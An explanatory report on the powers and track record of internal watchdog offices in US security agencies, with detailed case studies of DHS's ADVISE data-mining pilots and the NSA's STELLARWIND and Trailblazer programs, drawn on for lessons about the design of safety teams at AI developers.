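# Internal watchdog offices in security agencies, and what their record implies for safety teams at AI developers

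## What internal watchdog offices are and what powers they have

An internal watchdog office reviews a government agency's conduct from within the executive branch, usually from inside the agency itself. Most large US departments have at least one. These offices matter more in security agencies because the usual outside checks work badly on secret programs. Courts hear a case only when someone brings it, and people do not sue if they do not know that an agency holds their phone records. Legislators depend heavily on what the agency tells them in closed briefings, and reporters depend on leaks. A watchdog official who has a clearance and works inside the agency can, in principle, examine the program directly.

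That official also works for the organization under review. In *Offices of Goodness*, the law professor Margo Schlanger (2014) describes three options for a legislature that wants an agency to respect a value besides its main mission, such as civil rights in policing. The legislature can try to make employees throughout the agency care about the value. It can give power to another agency that is already committed to it. Or it can create an office inside the agency to promote the value, an arrangement Schlanger sums up as "influence without authority".

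Similarly, at companies that develop advanced AI, the staff who assess whether a model is dangerous work for the firm that wants to release it. Security agencies have decades of documented cases in which internal watchdogs confronted a program their employer wanted, and people who design AI safety teams can use those cases to see which powers made a difference.

### Inspectors general

Under US law, an inspector general (IG) heads an agency's audit and investigation office and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Before 1978, some audit units answered to the managers whose programs they audited. A Senate committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest", and Congress responded with the Inspector General Act of 1978, which created 12 IGs. There are now 70, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

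The president nominates and the Senate confirms 35 of the IGs, including those at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Justice Department and the CIA. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly at smaller bodies. The National Security Agency is large, but its director chose its IG until Congress made the post a presidential appointment in 2014.

Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* and the section on appointments that follows it, the president may remove an inspector general (IG) at will, but must write to both houses of Congress 30 days ahead. Since a 2022 amendment, the letter has to contain "detailed and case-specific reasons". Early in 2025 the president removed 18 IGs without sending any such letter, and several sued. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court agreed that the removals were improper but declined to reinstate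 anyone at that stage, since the president could send the letters, wait a month and dismiss them all again. So the law only delays a removal by about 30 days and requires an explanation. Some reformers would allow removal only for cause, meaning for misconduct or neglect. Opponents answer that this would make it harder to remove an IG who is bad at the job. The Supreme Court's recent ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has left it unclear what limits Congress may still place on removal.

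IGs are in a stronger position on funding. Each year an IG sends a budget estimate to the agency's head, and the president's budget has to show Congress both that estimate and the amount the president requests. The IG can attach a comment if the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work. IGs at the large departments also have their own account in the appropriations law, which stops the department from quietly spending their money on something else.

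None of this helps if the White House withholds money that Congress has approved. In September 2025 its budget office withheld funding from the council through which IGs coordinate. The council shut down for over a month, and the shared website for IG reports went offline, along with several portals where people report fraud.

### Privacy offices, boards and data protection officers

The Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created DHS, also provided for two watchdogs with weaker protections than the department's IG. One is the Privacy Office, led by the chief privacy officer, which reviews systems that use personal data. The secretary of homeland security appoints and supervises the chief privacy officer and can dismiss them at any time. Congress learns the reasons promptly, but only after the dismissal. Section 142 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, which governs the post, contains no separate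 budget procedure like the IG's, so the office's money comes through the department.

The privacy officer has an unusual right to report directly to Congress without anyone in the department or the White House budget office first commenting on or amending the report. Congress added this right and the power to investigate in 2007. But the officer must offer each matter to the IG before opening an investigation. The IG has 30 days to decide whether to take it, and if the IG takes it but does nothing, the privacy officer must wait another 90 days before starting.

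The other DHS watchdog is the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL), which advises on policy and investigates complaints. The president appoints its head. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2021), the head reports directly to the secretary, but the secretary submits the annual report to Congress. In *Holding Homeland Security Accountable* (2023), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University and a persistent critic of DHS surveillance, counted 115 CRCL staff in 2022 in a department of about 260,000. CRCL could not subpoena the department's documents, and former officials reported that the department's component agencies could ignore its recommendations without fear of reprisal. At one point, the DHS intelligence office objected to CRCL reviewing its intelligence reports and persuaded senior officials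 to remove CRCL from the process. The Brennan Center wants these offices strengthened and reads the evidence accordingly, but CRCL is plainly in a weak position if the offices it reviews can have it removed.

Oversight boards are further removed from the agencies they review. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-member US board that reviews counterterrorism programs across many agencies and advises on them. It is in the executive branch but is not part of any agency it reviews, and Congress funds it separately. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them for staggered six-year terms. No more than three members can belong to the same party. The board's founding statute has no clause on dismissing members, and this omission later became the subject of a lawsuit.

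Under a 2018 regulation, every EU agency must appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how the agency handles personal data. The agency picks the officer for a term of three to five years, supplies staff and money, and may not instruct the officer on how to do the job. It can dismiss the officer early only with the consent of the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator. None of the American offices described here can count on an outside veto over dismissal.

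### How the tools work

An audit covers a whole program. The IG's staff notify the agency in writing of the audit's subject, scope and objective, then gather records, interview employees and compare what the program does with the law and its own rules. They report their findings and recommendations. An investigation concerns a person, such as an employee or contractor accused of misconduct, and can end in prosecution or dismissal. If a surveillance program is badly designed but everyone in it follows orders, an investigation may find no culprit, and only an audit or similar program review will identify the problem.

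The agency's head has six months to accept or refuse each of the IG's recommendations, and 12 months from the report's date to finish whatever that decision requires. If the agency misses the second deadline, the IG lists the recommendation in a report to Congress every six months until it is resolved.

Those semiannual reports are the routine channel to the legislature. The IG gives the report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to pass it to the committees and may add comments but may not change the text. For "particularly serious or flagrant problems," the IG uses a faster channel, the seven-day letter. The head must forward it within a week and, again, may add comments but may not change the text.

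Privacy reviews come earlier, before a system starts. At DHS they run in four steps:

1. The office that wants the system fills in a privacy threshold analysis, a short questionnaire about what the system does and whose data it uses. It has to do this for new systems and for changes to old ones.
2. The Privacy Office reads the answers and decides whether the system raises enough of a privacy question to need more work. If not, the review stops there.
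3. If it does, the office running the system drafts a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how the system handles personal data. It covers what the system collects and why, who receives the data, what choice people have and how the agency secures it.
4. The chief privacy officer approves the assessment or sends it back. DHS usually publishes approved assessments. It does not usually publish the questionnaires, which are far more numerous.

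The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before a federal agency builds or buys a system that handles information about identifiable people. The Act exempts national security systems, so it does not require an assessment for much of the most intrusive technology.

The questionnaire is short but important, because a system cleared on it alone never receives a full analysis, and outsiders will probably not know that anyone made that choice. The outcome also depends on who fills it in. The Brennan Center points out that privacy officers in DHS's component agencies report first to their own component's leaders and only then submit assessments to the chief privacy officer. Approvals can also become outdated. DHS's inspector general found in a 2020 audit that the Privacy Office had neglected its periodic reviews of existing systems, so an assessment could stay on the website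 while the system it described changed.

Of these tools, only the impact assessment is a required sign-off, meaning that a program may not start or continue without approval. The chief privacy officer can hold up a system that needs an assessment by withholding approval, at least on paper and for as long as the secretary backs the decision. IGs, CRCL and PCLOB can only recommend. A European data protection officer also only advises, but the advice has some force if the European Data Protection Supervisor agrees with it, because the supervisor can ban an agency from processing the data in question.

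### The right to see records, and how a secretary can close the file

An access right entitles a watchdog office to see records, systems and staff without the consent of the people under review. Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives an inspector general (IG) access to all records and other materials available to the agency that relate to the programs the IG oversees. Ordinary secrecy laws do not override this right. Congress can narrow it only with a statute that expressly mentions the IG and limits the access. Under a separate procedure for grand jury material, the attorney general has 15 days to grant or refuse a request.

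An IG's power to enforce the right of access is much weaker than the right itself. An IG can subpoena companies and private citizens and have a court enforce the demand, but may not use subpoenas on federal agencies. When officials unreasonably refuse a request, section 406 directs the IG to report the refusal to the head of the agency. That works if a middle manager is the one refusing, but does very little if the agency head is. The IG can then complain to Congress, as 47 IGs did in a joint letter in 2014 about three agencies that had withheld records. Congress strengthened the right of access two years later.

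Agencies have reasons to withhold information from their IGs other than a wish to hide it. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, gives the example of Operation Fast and Furious, a botched gun-trafficking investigation. The Justice Department gave its IG full access to the records but refused some of them to a hostile congressional committee. A judge later ordered the department to hand over disputed records, partly because the IG's public report had already disclosed much of their substance. The article warns that other agencies could tell their IGs less after seeing how cooperation weakened the department's position.

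An agency's head normally may not prevent an IG from starting or finishing a review. Section 417 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Special provisions concerning the Department of Homeland Security*, makes an exception for that department. When a review needs sensitive information about intelligence, counterterrorism, open criminal cases, undercover operations, confidential sources or similar matters, the IG works under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control". The secretary may then forbid the IG to carry out the review, see the information or issue a subpoena, if the secretary judges this necessary to keep the information secret, protect national security or avoid a "significant impairment" of US interests. The last of these grounds could be read broadly. The Treasury secretary has a similar power under the U.S. Code.

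A secretary who invokes section 417 must give the IG written reasons within seven days. The IG then has 30 days to send Congress a copy, along with a statement agreeing or disagreeing. This guarantees that hostile legislators will read about any use of the power, which may be why it goes unused. Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general since 2019, wrote to Congress in March 2026 that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Department of Homeland Security obstruction of OIG work*, 2026), even though the department was then refusing his staff a long list of records. Officials who only delay or attach conditions don't have to explain their actions in writing.

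### Leverage, and five questions to ask of each case

Leverage is an office's ability to get a program changed, delayed or ended when the people running it would rather continue. An office can be right, or have strong legal powers, and still lack leverage. An IG cannot order anything, and *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* traces the influence IGs do have to publicity, angry legislators, bad press and referrals to prosecutors, all of which depend on other people acting. An office with modest legal powers may therefore do better when Congress is already interested than a strong one does when it is not. This makes leverage hard to judge from the law, and a better test is what happened when an office and a program came into conflict. Five questions help in comparing these conflicts.

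1. How independent was the office? Independence is how far the people being checked are unable to appoint, dismiss, direct or reward the checker. Congress's auditors once wrote that it is largely "a state of mind of the auditor", which is fair, but nobody can inspect a state of mind and anyone can look up who signs the dismissal letter. Temporary heads are a doubtful case, since an acting IG who hopes for the permanent job has a motive to avoid trouble, although some IGs and their staff reject the idea that acting heads are any less independent.
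2. Who set its budget? Offices shrink without anyone abolishing them. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis in which the number of reports from some IGs fell dramatically in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, after staff cuts across the government.
3. What could it see, and when? A right to every record is worth little to an office that has not heard of the program, or that hears of it years late.
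4. Did the program need its sign-off? If so, the managers had to come to the watchdog. If not, the watchdog had to find them, and the program kept running in the meantime.
5. Did it have an outside recipient, meaning a legislature, court, regulator or public to which it could report directly? Here the details count for a lot, such as whether the agency could edit the report, how long it could sit on it, and whether the recipient had the clearance to read it.

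## ADVISE: a data-mining tool tested on real people without privacy review, 2003 to 2007

ADVISE was a data analysis system that the Science and Technology Directorate, DHS's research arm, developed from 2003 to 2007 at a cost of about $42 million. The name stands for Analysis, Dissemination, Visualization, Insight and Semantic Enhancement. The directorate tested it on real people's data without first completing the privacy impact assessments that DHS required. DHS suspended the tests in March 2007 and dropped the program that September, after critical reports from its Privacy Office and its inspector general. The dates only partly support the conclusion that these two internal watchdogs caught the program and stopped it.

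### What ADVISE did

The directorate wanted to help intelligence analysts find connections across databases that they otherwise had to search one at a time. *Data Mining* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes three stages.

1. Software loaded records from databases and sorted their contents into set categories, such as person, place or event. With free text, such as emails and reports, analysts often had to do the sorting by hand.
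2. The system merged the records into a semantic graph, a diagram in which each point is a person, event or organization and each line is a link between two of them.
3. An analyst searched the graph for everything linked to one person or place, or for everyone who fitted a pattern, such as all travelers from the United States to the Middle East in the next six months. The system could also send an alert when new records matched a pattern.

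Much of the privacy risk came from merging records. ADVISE joined records by exact matches, and GAO found that the tool could not distinguish people with similar identifying details. If a student shared a name with someone on the no-fly list, the graph might link the student to that person's records.

Two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, built the system. The directorate paid for pilot versions and expected the parts of DHS that liked ADVISE to take over the running costs, so it needed customers inside the department.

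### Why the pilots escaped review

The E-Government Act seemed to require an impact assessment for ADVISE, but the Privacy Office told the directorate that the tool did not need one because it held no data on its own. A deployment would need an assessment only when it first used personal data. This made some sense, since nobody could describe the data and purposes of systems that other parts of DHS had yet to design.

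GAO disagreed, because the Act applies before development and, under White House guidance, agencies should assess whatever they already know at that stage about a system's data and uses. DHS knew it wanted to put personal data into ADVISE. An early review could also have changed the software, for example by making analysts state a permitted purpose for each search, and such controls cost more to add later. DHS at first generally agreed with the report and told GAO it was writing a privacy guide that it would use to assess ADVISE. When GAO later followed up on its recommendations, DHS replied that an impact assessment was not well suited to a tool and pointed to the finished document, a guide to privacy for technology developers.

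Whether or not the tool alone needed a privacy assessment, the pilots did, because DHS guidance called for one before a pilot test. Even on the Privacy Office's reading, the directorate needed that assessment before it loaded people's records. *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Jay Cohen, the under secretary in charge of the directorate, was still calling ADVISE "little more than an empty framework" in 2007. The inspector general answered that the pilots had held personal data for one to two years.

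The DHS Office of Inspector General's *ADVISE Could Support Intelligence Analysis More Effectively* (2007) explains how this happened. Program managers thought the offices supplying the data had to do the privacy paperwork, although DHS rules made the directorate responsible. They also had little contact with the Privacy Office, which in 2003 consisted of the chief privacy officer and one assistant. With so few people, the office concentrated on technology projects that had a business case, the formal justification agencies must write for large investments. The directorate never wrote one for ADVISE, although the program was expensive enough to require one, so the Privacy Office gave ADVISE little attention.

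On June 27, 2006, the managers submitted their first privacy threshold analysis for a pilot. They described the pilot as a new development effort, though it had been operating for about 18 months. That detail comes from a list of questions the Privacy Office sent the directorate in March 2007. DHS later released the list to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, along with other internal papers and a letter from a department lawyer, Rosen (2008).

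Nine days after receiving that questionnaire, the DHS Privacy Office sent Congress its *Data Mining Report* (2006), which listed the department's data mining programs. ADVISE appeared only in a footnote, which explained that it was not listed because a tool does not itself mine data, though a particular use of it might. The inspector general found that the Privacy Office did not know pilots were already running on live data.

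The directorate and congressional staff knew more than the privacy office did. On April 4, 2006, the directorate listed the databases in its pilots and noted which ones held information about Americans. Later that month, DHS told congressional staff in a briefing document that one pilot had been operational since 2004. In September, congressional negotiators wrote that a prototype was using data on some US citizens, and they ordered the inspector general to review the program, according to a passage quoted by beSpacific, a law and technology research site. Congressional staff had heard about a working pilot before the department's own privacy officials understood that one existed, because the privacy office relied on questionnaires and knew only what program managers chose to write in them.

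### What the Privacy Office found in each pilot

By March 2007 the DHS Privacy Office was investigating ADVISE, after conversations with the directorate suggested that pilots had used personal data. The office's *ADVISE Report* (July 11, 2007) covers six actual or planned deployments.

| Deployment | Data | Dates | Privacy impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Vulnerability Integration System (TVIS), for DHS intelligence analysts | No-fly list, list of passengers for extra screening, border encounters, foreign graduate students, intelligence reports | May 2004 to early 2007 | Required but missing |
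| All-Weapons of Mass Effect (All-WME), at Livermore | Classified messages, some about people with weapons expertise | Tests in 2006 | Required but missing |
| ICE Demonstration, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Up to eight databases, including the no-fly list, foreign students and suspected visa overstayers | About two weeks in July 2005 | Required but missing |
| Remote Threat Alerting System (RTAS), for customs officials | 3.6 million commercial shipping records, plus census trade data | May 2005 to September 2006 | Impossible to determine |
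| Test facility at Johns Hopkins University | Invented data only | On hold in July 2007 | Not required |
| Biodefense Knowledge Management System, "Next Generation" version | None yet | Planned, on hold | Not yet due |

TVIS ran the longest. The directorate installed its first version in May 2004 and was still upgrading it in February 2007. TVIS merged different combinations of databases at different times. The Privacy Office concluded that an assessment would have required the directorate to specify which data it needed and why a test needed real people's records.

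The ICE Demonstration was far smaller. ICE supplied the data in June 2005, and the directorate used it for one presentation, which showed foreign students linked to more than one driver's license. Two years later, neither ICE nor the directorate could confirm which of the eight databases had been used in the demonstration, or how much of each.

In RTAS, the directorate looked for unusual cargo shipments. The shipping records had name fields, which could have held the names of companies or people. The directorate erased the hard drives when the pilot ended, so the Privacy Office could not find out which. Deleting data after a test is normally good privacy practice, but nobody had first written down what the data contained, so the deletion also destroyed the evidence.

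The Privacy Office did clear the directorate of breaking a different law, the Privacy Act, which requires a public notice for any set of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or number. The office decided that existing notices for the original databases covered the pilots where the Act applied. It also reasoned that a search for students with several licenses did not use anyone's name, so those merged data fell outside the Act. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in the Deseret News that the notices were too vague to alert people to how ADVISE would use their data. His complaint is fair, because few people reading a notice about one database would expect DHS to merge it with several others.

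On some points the inspector general's staff reached harsher conclusions than the Privacy Office, probably because they saw the work firsthand. The Privacy Office interviewed people and read documents, and reported that the biodefense project had not yet used ADVISE. The inspector general's auditors visited Livermore and watched a biodefense pilot running on ADVISE with personal data. The directorate wanted them to describe that pilot differently, but they refused.

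The two offices also differed on All-WME. The Privacy Office described it as a performance test that led to no operational decisions. The auditors found that analysts had used it to discover unknown links between organized crime and terrorism, and that data from the ADVISE pilots had gone into classified intelligence at least once. The Privacy Office concluded that the pilot had used no data about Americans, which put it outside the Privacy Act. But in its April 2006 list, the directorate had marked two of the pilot's sources, a foreign broadcast monitoring service and a nonproliferation research center, as likely to contain such data.

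### Why the program ended

GAO published its report on February 28, 2007, and the directorate shut down the pilots in March. A summary in the papers that Rosen released mentions an "all stop order" from the department's lawyers. GAO, which was acting at Congress's request, probably deserves most of the credit for the suspension, because neither internal office had reported by then. But the internal offices were already asking questions. The inspector general's audit had been under way since October, and the directorate had submitted draft assessments for two pilots in January.

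DHS meant the suspension to be temporary. The inspector general recommended ways to run ADVISE better, and the Privacy Office was willing to let it resume once the directorate had completed the paperwork. In July the directorate still planned another six-month test of TVIS. But on September 5 a DHS spokesman told the Associated Press that ADVISE was not expected to restart, because new commercial products did similar work and cost much less to maintain.

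A department caught breaking its own privacy rules has an obvious motive to blame the price. In this case, though, the inspector general had already collected plenty of evidence that ADVISE was expensive and unpopular:

- Installing it would cost at least $1 million, with about $400,000 a year to run it. The customs trade office declined it as too expensive.
- ICE did not think its buildings could supply the power and cooling for the ten to fifteen servers involved.
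- The directorate had hoped to put TVIS on more than 100 intelligence analysts' desks by summer 2007. Only one or two analysts had access at any time, and they got no better results than from Analyst's Notebook, a commercial program they already used.
- The budget had fallen from $14.5 million in 2005 to $2.5 million in 2007, and managers told the auditors that without a paying customer by 2008 the program would end.

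Privacy also affected demand. A senior official in the intelligence office, the main intended customer, told the auditors that the office would probably not buy ADVISE, citing privacy concerns and commercial alternatives. The suspension gave potential customers more time to look elsewhere. But a program could survive a privacy violation. Secure Flight, a DHS program for screening airline passengers, had also obtained real personal data for testing, and Congress blocked it. DHS then issued a privacy assessment, stopped using commercial data and prepared to begin tests in the fall of 2007. ADVISE could probably have recovered in the same way if there had been enough demand for it.

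The internal offices' main contribution was to establish what had happened. GAO had treated personal data largely as a future risk and had not examined the intelligence office's pilot. The inspector general and the Privacy Office showed that the directorate had already been using real people's records for years. The Privacy Office also identified two pilots, RTAS and the ICE Demonstration, that were not known outside DHS. Once the Privacy Office knew about the pilots, its required sign-off began to work as intended, and the directorate agreed not to load personal data again without the chief privacy officer's approval, though most of the testing was over by then.

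Some changes outlasted the program. The directorate appointed a full-time privacy officer, and the DHS Privacy Office asked for more compliance staff in its *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007). The office's *Data Mining* (2008) set out new privacy principles for the directorate's research projects. The principles applied only to research, however, and DHS later put a face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, into use before assessing it.

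## The National Security Agency: an inspector general told late and an audit kept secret

DHS's watchdogs lost track of ADVISE because program managers left it out of the paperwork. At the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, the inspector general was not told about a far more intrusive program for ten months because the White House controlled who could know about it. The Defense Department's inspector general did have access to a second NSA program, a data analysis system called Trailblazer, and criticized it after a long examination. But the audit stayed secret for six and a half years, and the FBI searched the homes of people who had requested it.

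### Warrantless surveillance begins

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some communications entering or leaving the United States without court orders. Until then the agency had needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that Congress set up under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The program, code-named STELLARWIND, covered the contents of phone calls and emails and their metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Analysts started from a suspect's phone number, mapped everyone who had been in contact with it, and usually mapped those people's contacts too. The authorization lasted 30 days, but the president kept renewing it until early 2007.

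The fullest account of the watchdog's role is a working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which leaked in 2013. According to the draft, the agency targeted about 37,664 phone numbers and email addresses for content collection, 92% of them foreign. The office was writing about its own work, so the account may be favorable to the office in places, but much of what it records embarrasses the agency.

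### Who could tell the inspector general

General Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, could clear operational staff for the program himself, and he later let the program manager do it. He needed White House approval to tell members of Congress, judges of the surveillance court, the phone companies' outside lawyers, or his own inspector general.

More than 190 people knew about STELLARWIND within 30 days. The court's chief judge learned of it in January 2002. By June, more than 500 people knew, but not the inspector general, who got his clearance in August 2002.

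The office later tried to find out why it had been told late, but could not settle the question. The NSA's general counsel said the president would not allow an earlier briefing. Hayden did not specifically remember the reason, but thought an earlier briefing had seemed inappropriate while nobody knew how long the program would last and operations were still settling down. The IG pointed out that he had taken the job only in April 2002, so the White House or the agency's leaders may not have wanted to brief a new or acting IG.

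Hayden's explanation is weak because people are most likely to misunderstand a program's rules in its first months, as they did here. To his credit, he and the general counsel wanted the IG involved by the summer of 2002, and he recalled having to "make a case" to the White House for it.

The program had some internal checks in the meantime. The NSA's lawyers knew of it from the first day and rejected proposed targets that did not fit the president's terms. The compliance staff of the directorate that ran the program knew within a week, but at first they had too few people and no good method for reviewing this kind of collection. All of them worked for the managers running STELLARWIND.

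### The opinion he was not allowed to read

The legal case for the program rested on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. On December 8, 2003, the IG and the NSA's deputy general counsel met a Justice Department official to discuss the metadata collection and the IG's upcoming audit. They asked to see the opinion. David Addington, the vice president's counsel, who had drafted the president's authorization, turned up unexpectedly and refused. He said any request had to come from Hayden, who never made one. When the NSA's general counsel asked separately, Addington also refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a secure phone line.

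An IG's statutory right to records would not have helped much, because it covers only records the agency has, and the NSA did not have the opinion. The deputy general counsel understood that the White House regarded the opinion as confidential legal advice to the president.

A phone company that supplied data had more success than the inspector general. In June 2003 it asked for written assurance from the attorney general that the program was lawful, and in August it got a letter saying so. The letter was not the full legal opinion, but the company had leverage that the inspector general lacked, because it could have stopped cooperating.

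The IG told the reviewers that the refusal had not impaired his oversight, because he and the agency's lawyers had reached their own conclusion that the program was lawful. But he found it strange that the NSA had to run "a secret program that everyone knew presented legal questions" without knowing the legal theory behind it.

Events in March 2004 make his confidence look misplaced. The Office of Legal Counsel reviewed the program again and concluded that the way the NSA was carrying out one of its four parts, the bulk collection of internet metadata, broke the surveillance law. The NSA's leaders, its lawyers and the IG had all thought this part was legal because, they reasoned, the agency did not "acquire" a communication until an analyst selected it. WBUR (2009), citing a later review, reported that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, had signed off on the program for two and a half years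 and did not know the exact nature of the operations beyond wiretapping until March 2004.

On March 11 the White House counsel signed the renewal in place of the attorney general, and Hayden continued the program. Eight days later the president withdrew the authority to collect bulk internet metadata, and the NSA stopped collecting it on March 26. In July the surveillance court restored most of that authority, but limited which data links the agency could tap and how many people could see the results. The program's one interruption therefore came from Justice Department lawyers whose approval the White House was used to having, and they did not stop it immediately.

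### What changed after the IG arrived

From August 2002 until the program ended, the office produced 12 formal reports and drafted 14 notices of violations for the president's counsel. It investigated particular incidents and tested whether the agency's controls kept analysts within the terms the president had set, and three changes followed.

- Some operational staff had broken the rules without knowing it, because Addington would not let them read the authorization. The IG traced two early violations mainly to this secrecy. He recommended written instructions, and from March 2003 Hayden issued a letter explaining the authority each time the president renewed it.
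- The IG found in February 2003 that the agency had not reported violations to its usual overseers, because none of them had the clearance to read such a report. He advised Hayden to report them to the president.
- At the IG's suggestion, senior staff with clearances began meeting every month to go over problems.

These fixes were useful, but they all helped the agency follow the president's order more exactly and did not test whether the president could lawfully give it.

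The new reporting channel also changed what the NSA told the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, which receives reports of unlawful intelligence activities. Every quarter the NSA told the board that its director knew of no such activities beyond those it had reported. From March 2003, this statement excluded anything already disclosed to the president. That made it accurate, but the board learned only that there might be something it could not see. The details went to the White House, which had ordered the program and was keeping it secret. The NSA (2009) was still using similar wording in a quarterly report from July 2009.

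Publicity did more to change the program's legal basis. After *The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, one of the companies asked for a court order requiring it to hand over phone records, and the surveillance court issued one in May 2006. Orders for the contents of calls and emails followed in January 2007. Complying with the order for foreign targets took so much work that the number of them under collection fell from 11,000 to 3,000. Congress then changed the law to make this collection easier.

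The 2008 law also required a full review by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. This time the IGs had to report to specific congressional committees. They found that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and that most intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming specific successes, according to the Office of Speaker Pelosi's *IGs Report on President Bush’s Warrantless Surveillance Program*. The public got a short version in July 2009 and the rest in 2015, according to Gizmodo's *Officials Knew the Legal Basis for an NSA Spying Program Was Bullshit*.

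### The agency's case for secrecy

In the fall of 2001, officials widely expected another attack in the United States. The NSA calculated that an ordinary application to the surveillance court took four to six weeks to produce any data, and an emergency one took a day or more. Terrorists could change phone numbers faster than that. Officials considered asking Congress to amend the law but apparently feared that a public debate would reveal how the agency collected intelligence.

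Hayden also pressed the White House to let him brief the other branches of government. By January 2007 he had given members of Congress and their staff more than 49 briefings, and he said nobody at them ever told him to stop. But briefings were a poor substitute for a review, because the court's chief judge could read a short legal memorandum but not keep it to study, and the government did not ask the court to rule on STELLARWIND's legality.

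These arguments support telling few people, but they do not explain why 500 people could be told but not the agency's IG, who handled highly classified material as part of the job. The secrecy also caused some of the violations the IG later had to investigate.

### Trailblazer and its cheaper rival

Before 2001, the NSA could not make sense of the digital traffic it could already collect. In March 2000 Hayden approved Trailblazer, a plan to buy a large analysis system that contractors would build mostly from commercial technology. The first working version was due in 2009.

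A small team inside the agency had been building its own system, ThinThread, to sort internet traffic automatically and encrypt data about Americans so that analysts could not see whose it was. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) gives both sides of the dispute. ThinThread's supporters said it was far cheaper and protected privacy better. They were also suspicious because some of Hayden's senior officials had come from SAIC, the contractor that won the early Trailblazer work. Hayden answered that ThinThread could not handle the volume and variety of modern communications, and his lawyers worried that it would still collect too much data about Americans, even if that data was encrypted.

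The legal worry was reasonable. The NSA Office of the Inspector General records that in December 1999 the Justice Department rejected an NSA plan to trace contacts through American phone numbers, because the surveillance law did not permit it even if the numbers were masked from analysts. That argument is less comfortable in hindsight, since by late 2001 the NSA was tracing Americans' contacts under STELLARWIND. According to The Intercept, parts of ThinThread's analysis software went into that program without the privacy protections.

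### The audit

In September 2002 three former members of the ThinThread team, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. Diane Roark, a Republican staffer on the House Intelligence Committee, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, supported the complaint from inside the agency, according to an article in The American Conservative that firmly sides with the complainants.

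The Pentagon's IG had the advantage of being outside the NSA. The agency is part of the Defense Department, but its director did not appoint or supervise this IG. The auditors set up a temporary office at NSA headquarters. Drake visited about 12 times in 18 months and gave the auditors test reports and emails. The audit team later said his help had led them to information that the program staff did not readily provide. Many people asked not to be named in the report because they feared reprisals from management.

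The result was the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), dated December 15. Censors have blacked out most of the released text, but two main findings remain legible, and the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes both. The first was that the NSA was spending money inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available. The second was that its modernization effort might produce a less capable system that would take longer and cost much more.

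Earlier reviews had also found problems with Trailblazer. A study that the House Intelligence Committee ordered in 2001 found the program poorly executed, and in September 2004 the NSA's own IG criticized excessive labor rates and improper cost increases in one of the program's contracts.

ThinThread also had weaknesses. An evaluation in March 2002 found no technical problem that would prevent its use, but it also found hardly any documentation, no clear statement of goals and too few staff to install and maintain it. The auditors did not show that it would have worked across the whole agency. Privacy also does not seem to have been a large part of their inquiry, as emptywheel's blog post on the released text, *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, points out.

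The NSA disputed much of the report. Its director said leading experts had assessed the situation and that he was confident in the agency's approach. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. One of those called for an independent assessment of Trailblazer before a major decision on the program, due in December 2004. The agency had agreed in August 2004 to set up a review team, but the assessment had not begun when the final audit appeared. In February 2005 the NSA said it had postponed the decision until late in the fiscal year, which would leave time for the review.

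The two IGs failed for different reasons. The NSA's IG could not examine STELLARWIND in its first months because he did not know it existed. The Pentagon's IG had ample access to Trailblazer and reached a clear conclusion, but the NSA director, who had the most direct power to act on it, disagreed. The audit's classification kept it from the press and the public, and limited what people with clearances could say about it. Patrick Eddington, an aide to a Democratic congressman, read the full version, and in 2017 he was suing the Defense Department to release more of it.

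The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending around $1 billion by the usual estimates. The audit may have contributed to that decision, but by then the program was in obvious trouble and *The Baltimore Sun* was reporting on it. The public first saw the audit, heavily censored, in June 2011, after the Project On Government Oversight requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What happened to the people who complained

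Drake was one of the *Sun*'s sources. He had concluded that the official channels had changed nothing, according to the Government Accountability Project (2018), which represents whistleblowers and acted for him. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five people behind the complaint while investigating the leak about warrantless wiretapping. Drake's supporters say he had nothing to do with that leak.

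Agents came to Drake's house on November 28, 2007. He told them he had given a reporter unclassified information, but acknowledged that some of it might have been classified. The NSA suspended his access to classified information, and in April 2008 it moved to revoke his clearance and dismiss him. He resigned two days later.

In 2010 the Justice Department charged Drake with felonies that carried up to 35 years in prison. The Project On Government Oversight found that most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with the help he gave the auditors. The case collapsed in June 2011, when the government balked at putting classified material in evidence, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon Releases Once-Secret Report In Drake Case* (2011). Drake pleaded guilty to exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, a misdemeanor, and a judge gave him probation and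 community service.

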